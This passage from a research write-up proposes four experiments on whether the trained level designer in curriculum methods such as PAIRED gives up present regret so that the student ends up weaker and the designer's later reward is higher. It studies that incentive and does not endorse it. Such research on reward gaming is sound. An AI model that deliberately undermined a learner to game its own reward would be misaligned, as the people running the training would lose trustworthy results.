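The four tests below are proposals. None of the studies described so far ran any of them on a trained designer rewarded with regret, although some came close.

The most informative would be to freeze the student at several points in training and search for the level with the highest regret. For PAIRED, the antagonist would have to be frozen too, and the search should use relative regret, since that is what the designer receives. Otherwise a designer that was maximizing its actual reward could appear to be giving up true regret. The first quantity to measure is

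Sacrifice = (highest reward found) − (reward for the designer's own level)

The experimenter would then copy all the networks and continue training from the same point in two ways. In one copy, the players train for a while on the designer's levels. In the other, they train on the highest-paying levels from the search. The designer then takes over again in both copies, and the second quantity is

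Later gain = (its later reward in the first copy) − (its later reward in the second)

In the three-level example, a designer that started with C would sacrifice 0.7 and gain 8.1 over the next nine rounds, while one that started with S would sacrifice 0.1 and gain 6.3. A designer that exploits only the present gap would sacrifice almost nothing. A designer with collapsed exploration might sacrifice a lot, but its later gains should average about zero over many runs, because it did not choose its levels for their later effects. A single run could mislead, since a designer can get stuck on a level like S by accident.

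The search could produce false positives. If a student solves a level half the time, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so among 10,000 such levels about ten would look hopeless by luck. *No Regrets* deals with the same problem by replaying the worst levels before reporting results on them. A designer that adapts slowly could also seem to make a sacrifice when it is still building levels that suited the student earlier. Testing its levels against earlier copies of the student would reveal this.

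Two published measurements resemble parts of this test. The ACCEL paper tested saved students on different generations of levels, and *No Regrets* scored 2,500 random levels against a fixed student. Neither compared a designer's choice with the best level available or followed what happened afterwards.

A second test would replace the designer in the middle of a run. Once the student has stopped improving, several copies of it could continue with the old designer, a new untrained one, a designer from another run, or random levels. If the student recovers on random levels, its own exploration can't be the whole problem. If it recovers only when it also explores more, the designer and the student's exploration probably both contributed. If a new designer still receives only the one-level reward and soon settles on the same levels, that would point to the present gap as the cause. For a replay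 method, the equivalent test is to empty the store. Mediratta and colleagues replaced PAIRED's designer with random edits, but for whole runs, so they didn't test whether a student can recover after training on a trained designer's levels.

A third possibility is to rotate designers among several students, as in context swapping. If a designer was pursuing a long-run incentive, that behavior should then fade, while it could continue to exploit the present gap. The students should start from the same weights and trade designers after every update, so that they stay similar enough for a fair comparison. A change in the levels would be informative only if a control group that changed designers at random intervals did not show it as strongly.

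The last test would give PAIRED's designer credit for regret on later mazes and change nothing else. Separate groups of runs could credit the designer with none, half or nine-tenths of the next maze's regret. If the students became weaker as this share grew, and the designers began to give up regret on some mazes and gain more on later ones, the long-run incentive would be the likely cause. The group with no such credit would show how much regret designers appear to give up through noise and slow learning alone. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the designer might be unable to learn which mazes weaken a student. Giving the designer's critic the student's recent test scores would make this easier to learn, provided every group got the same information.

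Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. In 2021, one PAIRED run of 250 million steps took Jiang and colleagues about 160 hours on a single GPU, so three groups of ten runs would have taken 4,800 hours. Simulators that run entirely on the GPU have since cut training times by a factor of hundreds or more, according to *No Regrets*. It would still make sense to begin with a game as small as the three-level example, where the right answer for each discount factor is known. If a designer trained on the whole-training return could not learn to choose S or C there, the same failure in a maze would be very weak evidence about its incentives.
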